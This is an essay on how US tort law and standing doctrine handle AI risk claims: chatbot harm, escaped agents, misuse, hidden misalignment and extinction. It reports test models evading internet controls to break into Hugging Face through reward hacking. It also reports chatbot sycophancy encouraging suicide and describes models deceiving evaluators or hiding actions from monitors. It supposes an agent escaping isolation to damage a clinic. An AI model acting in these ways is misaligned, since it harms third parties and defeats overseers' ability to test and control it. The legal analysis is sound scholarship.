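# AI risk arguments in court: which ones fit legal doctrine and standards of proof

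## What a court needs before it can act on a claim of danger

Civil courts settle disputes between particular parties. A plaintiff claims that a defendant wronged them and asks the court to make the defendant pay or behave differently. Since 2025, American courts have received a growing number of these cases about general-purpose AI systems. Most rest on tort law, the largely judge-made law of civil wrongs such as injuring someone through carelessness. Tort law applies to new technologies by default, before legislatures act. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that tort law will largely govern the leading AI developers until lawmakers impose serious regulation that applies before harm occurs.

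An argument about AI risk that persuades a legislature may fail in court. Suppose a credible group of researchers puts the chance of a disaster from some class of AI system at 5%. A legislature may find that ample reason to act, because a small chance of an enormous loss is still a large expected loss. It need not identify who would be to blame or who would be harmed. A civil court has to decide whether a particular defendant wronged a particular plaintiff, and it normally must find each element of the claim more likely than not. A plaintiff who offers only the 5% figure appears to be showing that the disaster will probably not happen.

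Whether that sinks the case depends on what the plaintiff has to prove, which in turn depends on the kind of claim.

### Five claims about AI

Some of the claims below involve an alignment failure, in which an AI system acts on aims that its developer or user did not intend.

In a chatbot-harm claim, the plaintiff alleges that a chatbot encouraged or validated a user's suicidal or delusional thinking, and that someone was injured or died. In August 2025 the parents of sixteen-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They allege that the chatbot advised their son on suicide and offered to help draft his note, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that by July 2026 OpenAI faced about two dozen suits over suicide and other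 harm, and that plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. The relevant alignment failure is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users and flatter them when it should question their beliefs or plans.

The escaped-agent claim is that an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, acted outside its permitted environment while pursuing a task and damaged a third party. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a real instance. In July 2026, models under test got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI names reward hacking as a main cause. An agent hacks its reward when it completes a task in an unintended way that scores well. For example, a program playing an old boat-racing game collected the same targets over and over and never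 finished the race.

The misuse claim is that a person used a model to commit a serious crime or attack that better safeguards would have prevented. In February 2026, an eighteen-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Families sued OpenAI, alleging that it negligently failed to report the shooter to the authorities after her account had been flagged for "gun violence activity and planning", Michigan Public (2026) reported. Misuse is usually a failure of safeguards rather than of alignment. A model that helps a user plan a crime is doing what the user wants, and the fault lies in a filter that let the request through or a ban that the user could evade. A real case can involve both kinds of failure. OpenAI says it banned the shooter's account in June 2025 and she opened another, but the judge in the Tumbler Ridge cases has also called ChatGPT's responses to her, as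 a self-described minor with mental health problems, a central issue, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

The hidden-misalignment claim is that a model has goals or dispositions that tests do not reveal and that may later cause serious harm. With hidden misalignment, researchers worry most that a model will deceive its evaluators, either by behaving well because it has recognised a test or by hiding what it is doing from the people and programs that monitor it. The extinction claim is that AI far more capable than people will probably escape human control and kill everyone, or that the likelihood of this is unacceptable. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct the system or shut it down.

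Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in November against five AI companies, makes allegations close to both claims. The plaintiffs allege that the companies do not fully understand their own systems and cannot reliably control them. They also cite Anthropic head Dario Amodei's estimate that there is a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly".

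The chatbot-harm, escaped-agent and misuse claims start from an injury that somebody has already suffered. The hidden-misalignment and extinction claims start from a danger.

### From complaint to judgment

Negligence is the most general legal form for a claim about a past injury. To win, the plaintiff must prove every element. The defendant must have owed the plaintiff a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure people in the plaintiff's position. The defendant must have breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would have. The breach must be a but-for cause of the injury, meaning that the injury would not have happened without it. It must also be a proximate cause, meaning that it is closely enough connected to what made the conduct wrongful. Finally, the injury must be of a kind that the law compensates. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability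 for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 primer for non-lawyers, also covers duty, breach and both kinds of causation. Duty can be easier to establish than it sounds. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) write in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract, at least where the harm is to people's bodies or property.

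A plaintiff does not have to prove all this at the start. A federal case begins when the plaintiff files a complaint and serves a copy on the defendant, as U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases* explains. The complaint gives the plaintiff's account and asks for a remedy. It is not evidence, however alarming its claims are.

The defendant can answer with a motion to dismiss. According to U.S. Courts, the grounds include that the law recognises no such claim or that the plaintiff lacks standing, a real stake in the dispute. At this stage, the judge generally assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would add up to a legal wrong. In federal court, those facts must make the claim at least plausible. California's state courts, where the Raines sued, use a similar motion called a demurrer. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports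 that OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss those suits in September 2026. In a separate suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. Those arguments concern duty and foreseeability (whether a reasonable person in OpenAI's position would have anticipated harm of this general kind). A judge who accepts them can end the case before any witness testifies.

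A plaintiff who gets past this stage has won less than headlines tend to suggest. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* describes a five-page ruling in which a federal judge let a suit go forward. The judge decided that the suit did not overlap too much with another case in state court, and left for later whether ChatGPT had fed anybody's delusions. Even a ruling that reaches the legal merits at this stage, such as the 2025 order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a chatbot user's death, assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

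The next stage is discovery, in which each side can require the other to hand over relevant evidence. The judge may set the discovery schedule while a motion to dismiss is still pending, so the stages can overlap. Discovery is especially important in AI cases because the developer holds most of what a plaintiff needs, including conversation logs, test results and internal warnings. The parties may also dispute who can see this material. OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Tumbler Ridge court to keep the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT under seal. CP24 reports that Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on December 3, 2026, apart from narrow redactions and a separate arrangement for exchanges about weapons and explosives. She found that the defendants had not shown specific, compelling grounds for secrecy, but her order did not decide whether OpenAI was negligent.

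The judge also decides which expert witnesses the jury may hear, and will exclude one whose method is too unreliable. A party making a claim about how a model came to behave as it did can lose the case if its expert is excluded. Around the same time, either side may ask for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas's outline of a civil case, that decision depends on whether the parties still dispute any fact that matters. If they do, the case goes to trial before a jury or a judge alone.

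Van der Merwe and colleagues note that parties settle the vast majority of viable tort claims before judgment, and that a final judgment can come years or even decades after filing. So many of the first AI cases may end in payments, with few findings about what AI systems did.

### Who has to prove what, and how firmly

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two obligations. The burden of production is the obligation to bring enough evidence that a reasonable jury could find in one's favour. The judge decides whether a party has met it, mostly at summary judgment. The burden of persuasion is the obligation to convince whoever decides the facts. A plaintiff who argues only that nobody can rule out hidden goals in a certain model fails to meet the burden of production, because no jury could infer from general ignorance that this model has such goals. A plaintiff with transcripts in which the model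 plans to mislead its testers might well meet that burden and still fail to persuade the jury.

In most civil cases the standard of proof is the preponderance of the evidence. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, has a model instruction that requires jurors to find the claim "more probably true than not true". California's state courts use nearly the same words, and *California Civil Jury Instruction CACI 200* adds that jurors who cannot decide whether something is more likely true than not must conclude that the party did not prove it.

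Under that rule, uncertainty on a point in a civil trial counts against whoever has to prove it, and the plaintiff has to prove the elements of negligence. The burden can fall on the other side for particular issues, as it did on OpenAI when it wanted the Tumbler Ridge logs sealed. Advocates of precaution in AI policy often reason the opposite way, treating deep uncertainty about advanced AI as itself grounds for restraint.

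Some issues require more than a preponderance. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 201. Highly Probable* (2025) defines "clear and convincing" proof as proof that a fact is highly probable. California requires it, for example, before a jury may award punitive damages, which a defendant pays as punishment on top of compensating the plaintiff. Criminal prosecutors must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

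What a plaintiff must prove also depends on the remedy. Damages mostly compensate for injuries that have already happened. An injunction orders someone to do something or stop doing it, which can prevent future harm, and a court can grant a preliminary injunction before any trial. In April 2026 a woman told a San Francisco court that she was in immediate danger from a former boyfriend and that he would go back to ChatGPT to plan threats and violence. The judge ordered that his account stay blocked, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. So courts do act on future danger from the use of an AI system. But this case involved a danger to one woman from one named man, and the order covered a single account that OpenAI had already suspended.

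### Proving a harm and proving a risk

The plaintiff with the 5% figure may have a stronger case than it seemed, because "more likely than not" is a standard for proving facts, and a risk can itself be a fact. Suppose a factory has sold 10,000 identical heaters and 100 have caught fire. The owner of another heater from the same batch cannot show that it will burn, because it very probably won't. But the owner can show, almost beyond argument, that it carried about a 1% risk of fire when it left the factory.

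If the law requires the plaintiff to prove that a disaster will happen, the evidence must show that the disaster is more than 50% likely. If the law requires the plaintiff to prove only that the chance of disaster is at least 1%, the evidence must show that this claim is more than 50% likely to be true, and the disaster itself can be very unlikely.

A negligence claim involves both risk and actual harm. For breach, the jury asks whether the defendant took reasonable care given the dangers a reasonable person would have foreseen. Injury and causation concern harm that occurred. A well-proved 1% risk can therefore strongly support a finding of breach, but it doesn't show that an injury occurred.

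A further problem with AI is that some risk estimates are not based on counts of past events. The heater figure rests on a count of fires. The chatbot-harm claim might one day rest on something similar, since companies hold records of very many conversations. There are no known past cases of superhuman AI to count, and Amodei's 25% is one informed person's degree of belief. A plaintiff could easily prove that he stated it, and the statement may help to show what his company foresaw, but proving that the chance is 25%, or even above 1%, would be much harder.

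When experts disagree about a risk, the preponderance standard can also lead a judge to a different conclusion than a policymaker would reach. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 40% chance that the pessimists are right and a system carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and a 60% chance that the optimists are right and it carries none. A policymaker would average the two and plan for a 4% risk. If the legal question is whether the 10% risk exists, the judge must find that the plaintiff has not proved it. If the two probabilities were reversed, the judge would have to find that the full 10% risk exists, although the average would be only 6%.

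Much depends on how the plaintiff words the risk. Experts disagree about whether a system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Even so, a plaintiff might comfortably prove that a reasonable person with the developer's evidence would have put the chance at several percent, because that is a claim about the evidence rather than the system. Negligence law leans toward the second wording because it judges defendants by what a reasonable person would have anticipated at the time.

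Only some legal doctrines treat a proved risk as enough. An ordinary negligence suit for damages also requires an injury, but a court may grant an injunction against harm that is only threatened, and legislatures can authorise officials to act on danger alone. The hidden-misalignment and extinction claims depend on a doctrine that accepts risk without injury. They may need it as early as the motion to dismiss, when the defendant objects that nobody has yet been hurt. The chatbot-harm, escaped-agent and misuse claims can proceed without one.

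## Who may sue over a harm that has not happened

In federal court, a defendant who objects that nobody has yet been hurt is challenging the plaintiff's standing to sue. The Constitution lets federal judges decide only "cases" and "controversies", and the Supreme Court reads those words as setting three requirements. The plaintiff must have an injury that is concrete, personal to them, and either past or imminent. The defendant's conduct must have caused the injury, and a ruling for the plaintiff must be likely to remedy it. A plaintiff who fails to meet any of these requirements loses before the judge considers whether the defendant did anything wrong.

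### How likely the injury must be

The U.S. Supreme Court set the strictest wording in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA*, decided five to four in 2013. Lawyers and human rights, labour and media organisations challenged a law that let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. They often spoke with people they thought the government was watching. The appeals court had accepted an "objectively reasonable likelihood" of interception, but the Supreme Court required a "certainly impending" injury. It objected that the plaintiffs' fear depended on five guesses in a row. The government would have to target their contacts, choose this law over its other powers, get approval from the surveillance court and succeed in intercepting the contacts' communications, and the plaintiffs would have to be parties to the intercepted conversation.

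Some of the plaintiffs had spent money to avoid being overheard, such as by flying abroad to talk in person. The Court refused to count that spending as an injury, because otherwise anyone could gain standing by paying to guard against a remote danger. The programme was secret, so the plaintiffs could hardly know whether they were targets, but the Court did not reduce their burden for that reason.

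In a footnote, the Court conceded that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm instead. A year later, in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*, it unanimously treated the two phrases as alternatives. An anti-abortion group feared prosecution under Ohio's law against false campaign statements. Past enforcement supported that fear, since a congressman had already filed a complaint against the group and a state panel had found probable cause. The Court has not said what percentage makes a risk substantial.

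Whether someone may sue over a future harm also depends on the remedy they seek. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit-reporting company had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. It had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses, and the Court let those people recover damages. The other 6,332 had faced only a risk that someone would see the alert, and the Court held that they could not recover damages for a risk that had not materialized. But it said that a person exposed to a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk may seek an injunction. It left open whether distress at knowing about a risk could count as a separate injury.

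Organisations can sue on behalf of their members, if at least one member would have standing, or over injuries to themselves. *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) limits the second kind of suit. Doctors and medical groups opposed to abortion challenged FDA decisions that had made an abortion drug easier to obtain, although they neither prescribed nor used it. The groups claimed they were injured because they had spent money studying the drug and campaigning against it. The Court unanimously held that an organisation cannot "spend its way into standing" in this way. An AI safety group would likewise not gain standing by moving its staff onto the study of a dangerous model.

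### Two to four cancers

The first route can work even when the risk to each member is tiny. In 2004 the Environmental Protection Agency exempted some uses of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, from an international ban. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that the agency had allowed too much. Its expert expected the new production to cause more than 10 deaths, 2,000 nonfatal skin cancers and 700 cataracts.

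The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, at first dismissed NRDC's challenge to an EPA rule because the yearly risk to the group's members was trivial. It changed its mind in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), after EPA's own expert explained that a lifetime figure suited this kind of risk better. The industry estimated that the rule gave each person a lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer of about 1 in 200,000, and EPA estimated 1 in 129,000. Across NRDC's nearly half a million members, that meant 2.5 expected cancers on the industry's figure and 3.9 on EPA's. Judge Randolph inferred that two to four members would develop cancer, which was enough for standing, though NRDC lost on the merits.

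If the cancers arise independently, the chance that at least one member gets cancer is about 92% using the lower figure and 98% using the higher. So the court could be nearly sure that the rule would hurt at least one member, though nobody could say which.

The decision is a weaker precedent than its numbers make it seem. Randolph expressly declined to say whether a quantitative approach was right, and he noted that appeals courts disagreed about small increases in risk. When Public Citizen, a consumer group with 130,000 members, challenged a safety standard for tyres, the D.C. Circuit (2007) required both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm with that increase included. It asked the group for more evidence, which the D.C. Circuit (2008) found insufficient. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an organisation normally has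 to identify the members who will be harmed, and cannot rely on the odds that some member will be. It made an exception for activities that affect every member.

### Why a much larger number might fail

An extinction claim fits that exception because it concerns everybody. A 5% chance of being killed is 10,000 times the risk of skin cancer that the industry conceded in the NRDC case. If standing depended only on the size of the risk, the extinction claim would be much stronger than the skin cancer claim.

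One difficulty is where the probability of harm comes from. Both sides in the NRDC case relied on the same quantitative model, built by the agency's expert, and their results differed by less than a factor of two. Estimates of extinction from AI have no such shared model. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of these estimates. It points out that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either, and argues that when a choice cannot be avoided, there is no alternative to rough and contested probabilities. It also addresses the objection known as Pascal's mugging, which is that if tiny probabilities matter, someone can block almost anything by alleging a big enough disaster. It replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny.

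That seems right as advice to a government. It is less persuasive to a judge, who, unlike a government, can decide that the plaintiff is not entitled to an answer from a court and leave the choice to somebody else. A plaintiff can also write 5% in a complaint as easily as one in a billion, so the judge still needs to ask where a large figure came from. The judge may ask as early as a motion to dismiss, when a defendant who disputes the facts on which the court's jurisdiction depends can make the plaintiff produce evidence.

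The risk also differs from the one in the NRDC case, where it was nearly certain that there would be victims but uncertain who they would be. A 5% risk of extinction threatens everyone, but there is a 95% chance that it won't happen. A judge who requires a "certainly impending" injury would dismiss a claim based on that risk, but a judge who requires only a "substantial risk" might well let it proceed. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), a climate case brought by states, the Supreme Court found standing and wrote that "the risk of catastrophic harm, though remote, is nevertheless real". A 5% chance of death would probably count as substantial if properly proved, but proving it would be difficult.

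A claim based on human extinction also depends on a chain of steps. Developers must build AI far more capable than people, it must have aims they did not intend, their tests must miss this, and it must escape control and then kill everyone before anybody can stop it. If each of these five steps is 80% likely given the ones before, their combined probability is only 33%. A long chain does not by itself rule out a suit, since the NRDC court accepted one running from production to emissions to ozone loss to illness. But scientists had measured those links, while most of the links in *Clapper* were decisions that officials and judges had yet to make. The extinction chain also contains many decisions that people have yet to make. A plaintiff could fairly answer that several routes lead to the same disaster and that their probabilities add up, but each route would still need evidence.

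The Supreme Court does not refuse standing merely because a concrete injury is widespread, though defendants will also argue that a danger to everyone is a matter for politics. It does refuse standing to people whose only complaint is that the government is breaking the law, because every citizen has that complaint equally. In *Juliana v. United States* (2020), a climate suit by young people, the Ninth Circuit accepted that some plaintiffs had concrete injuries from a global problem but dismissed the case because a court could not fix the problem. A later suit of the same kind also failed on standing before a unanimous panel, according to Reason's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Lighthiser v. Trump Kids' Climate Suit*. An order against one AI developer would raise a similar doubt about whether the court could provide a remedy, since the developer's competitors could carry on.

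### The suit to stop the Large Hadron Collider

American courts have already dealt with a claim that a machine might kill everyone. In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner, acting without a lawyer, sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that the European laboratory CERN was about to switch on near Geneva. Judge Gillmor (2008), in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al*, set out their three theories. The collisions might start a reaction that turned the Earth into a "strangelet", a lump of exotic matter; create a microscopic black hole into which the Earth would fall; or produce a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle, and set off a runaway reaction. The plaintiffs acknowledged in their complaint that scientists had competing theories about what would happen.

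The plaintiffs had to identify a law that someone was breaking, so they argued that the National Environmental Policy Act required two American agencies, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation, to study the environmental impact before taking part. They also invoked the European precautionary principle, which the judge rejected at the hearing because it is not part of American law.

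The Act applies only to "major Federal actions". The agencies produced evidence that they had paid $531 million, less than 10% of the construction cost, and that the United States was a non-voting observer at CERN. Gillmor held that this involvement was not a major federal action and dismissed the case in September 2008 for lack of jurisdiction. She did not rule on the agencies' separate argument that the plaintiffs lacked standing. She wrote that the debate "is of concern to more than just the physicists", and that it belonged in the political process.

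Wagner appealed. Two years later, with the collider already running, the court of appeals affirmed because he lacked standing, a question Gillmor had not decided. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), a three-page ruling, the Ninth Circuit held that an injury requires "some credible threat of harm" and that Wagner had at most alleged that the experiments had "potential adverse consequences". He also failed to show causation, because CERN controlled the collider and the lack of an American impact statement would not cause the Earth's destruction. The court could not provide a remedy either, because Wagner had never properly served CERN with the lawsuit, so no order could bind it.

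Legal challenges in Europe also failed. A Swiss court dismissed a suit because a treaty gives CERN immunity in Switzerland, and the European Court of Human Rights refused emergency measures in a short e-mail that gave no reasons. The German Federal Constitutional Court (2010) rejected a complaint as insufficiently substantiated. *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) reported that the judges found the complainant could not give "a coherent account of how her fears would come about". They added that the size of the feared damage did not excuse her from explaining how the experiments could cause it.

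No court held a trial on the physics or decided what chance of destroying the Earth would make a threat credible. Nor did any court decide whether a judge could have stopped CERN itself if the plaintiffs had served it properly. The Ninth Circuit's ruling is also unpublished, so it does not bind later courts. A plaintiff claiming that AI risks extinction could sue American companies that fully control their own systems, and could quote their leaders' estimates of the danger. Such a suit would address much of the Ninth Circuit's reasoning on causation and some of its reasoning on remedy. The companies would still rely on its finding that a speculative fear is not an injury.

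### Judging science that a judge cannot follow

If a better-prepared plaintiff had reached a hearing, the judge would have had to decide whether the threat was credible, and the main safety paper was difficult even for physicists outside the field. Johnson (2009) argues in *The Black Hole Case* that courts should not give up when faced with this difficulty. He writes that expert witnesses are of limited help because nearly every expert fears for either their livelihood or their life. He proposes that judges assess how likely the safety assurance is to be wrong, using evidence that a lawyer can understand.

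He wants them to look first at the theory, and to trust it less if it is new and changing fast. CERN's safety argument had changed repeatedly. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. By 2001 two teams had shown that CERN's new collider might. In 2003 CERN's reviewers relied on the prediction that tiny black holes evaporate, and in 2004 a pioneer of the theory behind that prediction questioned it. In 2008 a new paper based its argument for safety partly on the survival of certain white dwarf stars.

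A judge can also look for ordinary mistakes in the work. The 2008 argument used eight stars, and the data for five of them came from a single paper. Before an earlier collider started, one safety team described a risk bound of 1 in 5,000 as leaving a comfortable margin, then revised its paper after Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, pointed out the problem. Johnson's remaining questions are whether groupthink or wishful thinking could have misled the people who did the work, and whether they had an interest in the answer. All five members of CERN's safety group were CERN physicists. Johnson remarks that a drug company would cause a scandal if it approved its own product this way.

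Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, adds that a safety case may depend on the science the experiment is meant to investigate. Nobody had observed a black hole evaporating, and the collider was one place where this might be observed. AI poses the same problem, since the most direct evidence of how a more capable system behaves comes from building it.

Johnson thought a disaster quite unlikely and took no position on whether a judge should have stopped the collider. He also saw the opposite danger, that objectors could halt any project too complicated for a layperson to understand. His method doesn't fully remove that danger. It helps a judge decide how far to trust an assurance of safety, but a worthless assurance is not evidence of danger, just as a bridge may be safe even if someone argues badly that it is.

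Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, separate those two questions with a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the proposition that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first term is the chance that the argument is sound and the disaster happens, and the second is the chance that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens. Suppose a report estimates the risk at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. The first term is then about one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the reported risk, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error.

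A 1 in 1,000 chance that a safety argument has a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top journals. In reply to the objection that a flaw could equally mean the true risk is lower, they say that a risk estimate of one in a billion has hardly any room to fall. They also accept that a second, independent safety argument would reduce the problem.

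Johnson's questions help estimate P(not A), but not P(X | not A), which someone has to estimate from what is known about the danger itself. Even a risk of one in a million is only a fifth of the individual cancer risk in the NRDC case. Under the formula, a defendant cannot treat a tiny calculated risk as conclusive, but the formula does not establish standing.

It also applies to the plaintiff's argument. Suppose an argument that AI will kill everyone would make extinction 90% likely if it were sound. A judge who gives it a 20% chance of being sound, and puts the risk at 2% if it is not, should estimate the overall risk at about 20%. That is still an enormous risk, but far below the plaintiff's figure. The calculation is simple, but the judge's estimates of the argument's soundness and of the 2% risk are hard to defend.

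### The five claims

An injured user has standing to bring the chatbot-harm claim, as does a relative or estate that the law allows to sue over a death. Proving that the chatbot caused the harm comes later and is harder, but standing requires only a fair connection between the two. After *TransUnion*, people who used the same chatbot without being harmed cannot get damages in federal court. Bereaved parents may also have difficulty getting a federal judge to order changes to the product, because a plaintiff needs standing for each remedy. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court refused an injunction to a man whom police had choked, because he had not shown that they were likely to choke him again.

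In the escaped-agent claim, a company whose systems the agent broke into has standing, but a company that fears being next has standing only if it can show that the danger to it in particular is substantial.

Families of people killed in an attack have standing to bring the misuse claim. They keep it if the attack was a predictable result of the developer's conduct, even though the developer will argue that the attacker acted independently. Someone who fears a future attack by an unknown criminal has a weaker case for standing than the plaintiffs in *Clapper*, who knew which government they feared.

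The hidden-misalignment claim usually fails for lack of an injury. The plaintiff has to show a substantial risk from a disposition that tests have not revealed, and *Clapper* suggests that courts will not relax this requirement even when the plaintiff cannot obtain the evidence. The claim is stronger if other evidence, such as internal records, indicates the disposition in a model that controls something the plaintiff depends on. A business that paid for the model might instead allege a financial injury, that it received less than it paid for, but this is a much smaller claim.

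A claim for damages over human extinction fails because nobody has been injured before the event and nobody would be alive to sue after it. A request for an injunction will probably also fail in federal court, mainly because the injury is too speculative and secondarily because an order against one developer might not prevent it. The number of people at risk should not defeat the request. State courts do not have to follow the federal standing test, and the November 2026 suit against five AI companies relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which has its own standing rule.

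## Foreseeability and the duty of care

A plaintiff with standing must still show that the developer wronged them. In a negligence suit over AI, the developer's obvious defence is that nobody could have foreseen the injury, since even the builders of these systems often cannot predict what they will do. That defence can apply to three elements of the claim, and it may fail on one but succeed on another.

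Suppose a developer tests an AI agent on a poorly isolated computer, and the agent gets onto the internet and damages a dental clinic's computers. A judge decides the question of duty, which is whether developers who test such agents must take care to protect outsiders like the clinic. A jury decides breach, which is whether a reasonable developer would have foreseen enough danger to isolate the computer properly. The jury also decides proximate cause, which is whether the damage to the clinic is the kind of harm whose risk made the poor isolation careless.

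Duty is a legal question for the judge, while breach and proximate cause usually go to the jury.

### Foreseeability in duty, breach and proximate cause

American courts have disagreed about whether foreseeability limits the duty of care since *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.*, which New York's highest court decided in 1928. As two guards pushed and pulled a man onto a moving train, he dropped a package of fireworks, which exploded. The shock knocked scales at the other end of the platform onto Helen Palsgraf. She sued the railroad and lost, four votes to three. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that the guards might have been careless toward the man and his package, but nothing suggested a danger to somebody standing so far away. "The risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed," he wrote, so the railroad had breached no duty to her. Judge William Andrews, dissenting,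 thought that everyone owes a duty of care to the world at large, and that the strangeness of the accident mattered only to proximate cause.

On this point, the Restatement (Third) of Torts is closer to Andrews. It is an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under its rule, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty of reasonable care. A judge may make an exception for a whole class of cases on grounds of principle or policy, but should leave foreseeability to the jury. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, reports that courts in Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists, but that those in the vast majority of states still do.

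For breach, the jury considers how likely and how severe the foreseeable harm was, and how burdensome it would have been to prevent. It doesn't need to ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the particular injury that occurred. Abungu borrows an example from the torts scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They are equally careless because they expose other people to the same dangers.

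Proximate cause depends on the injury that actually occurred. The Restatement limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. In one of its illustrations, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. Handing her the gun was careless because she might shoot someone. The broken toe did not result from that risk, since an unloaded gun would have broken it too, so the hunter isn't liable for the injury.

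California, where several leading AI developers have their headquarters, keeps foreseeability in the duty question but asks about it broadly. State law starts from a general duty of ordinary care. In *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), a guest cut his hand on a cracked tap that his host knew about and had not mentioned. The state's Supreme Court listed the considerations that could justify an exception to the general duty:

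- how foreseeable the harm to the plaintiff was, how certain it is that the plaintiff was hurt, and how closely the defendant's conduct is connected to the injury;
- how blameworthy the conduct was, and how far liability would help prevent future harm;
- what burden a duty would place on defendants and the community, and whether insurance is available.

*Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery Co.* (2011) settled how specific a judge should be when applying that list. A truck driver had stopped beside a freeway to eat, and a motorist veered off the road into the back of his trailer and died. A jury put 90% of the fault on the motorist and 10% on the truck driver. An appeals court then held that the driver's employer, a grocery company, had owed no duty. The California Supreme Court reversed, holding that a judge should ask whether a whole category of careless conduct is likely enough to cause this kind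 of harm, and should leave the details of the accident to the jury. A California judge who follows *Cabral* should therefore ask whether careless testing of AI agents can foreseeably damage other people's computers, and leave the question of how this agent reached this clinic for trial.

### How much detail the defendant must foresee

Any accident is unforeseeable if described in enough detail. The developer could truthfully say that nobody expected the agent to guess a reused password, take over a software supplier's update server and use it to corrupt the clinic's machines. The clinic could reply, also truthfully, that everybody in the industry knew an agent that could write and run code might damage someone's computers.

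Courts usually prefer the clinic's description. Abungu quotes Connecticut's highest court, which asked whether the injury "was of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a Scottish case that went to the House of Lords, workmen left an open manhole under a tent with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the paraffin vapour exploded and burned him badly. The boy won because it was foreseeable that a child playing with the lamps might get burned, even though the explosion was not.

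The rule leaves room for argument about what counts as the same kind of harm. A year later, the English Court of Appeal decided *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*. A worker had knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a vat of extremely hot liquid. A splash was foreseeable, but the cover instead set off a chemical reaction, and the liquid erupted over another worker a minute or two later. He was burned too, but he lost because the judges treated an eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash. A developer will want to rely on *Doughty*, and a plaintiff will prefer *Hughes*.

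A description of the risk can also be too general. If "AI may cause harm" were enough, proximate cause would not limit liability at all. If the agent's break-in sets off an alarm at the clinic and a neighbour who comes to look falls down the stairs, the fall is probably outside the risk, even though a badly isolated agent led to it, because people isolate test computers to protect other computers. Damage to the clinic's machines is plainly within the risk, and a developer would struggle to argue otherwise after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, which later plaintiffs can cite as notice.

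To show foreseeability, a plaintiff has to point to a kind of injury, and the hidden-misalignment claim describes only a way for a system to go wrong, which is deceiving its evaluators. The plaintiff must add what the model would do after passing its tests, such as damaging a power grid or stealing money. The extinction claim already names the harm. Company leaders have publicly warned of it, and those warnings may count as proof that they foresaw it. Foreseeability may be the easiest element of negligence for an extinction claim to meet, but the plaintiff still needs an injury.

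### Whether unpredictability should excuse the developer

Some legal scholars think AI makes these rules very hard to apply. According to Abungu, one of them, Yavar Bathaee, asks how a reasonable person could foresee what a system's own builders cannot. The argument for excusing developers has three premises. The first is that nobody can predict how a modern AI system will fail. The second is that a harm is foreseeable only if somebody could have predicted how it would come about. The third is that the unpredictability comes from the technology, so it is nobody's fault. Three scholars reject the conclusion, and each attacks a different premise.

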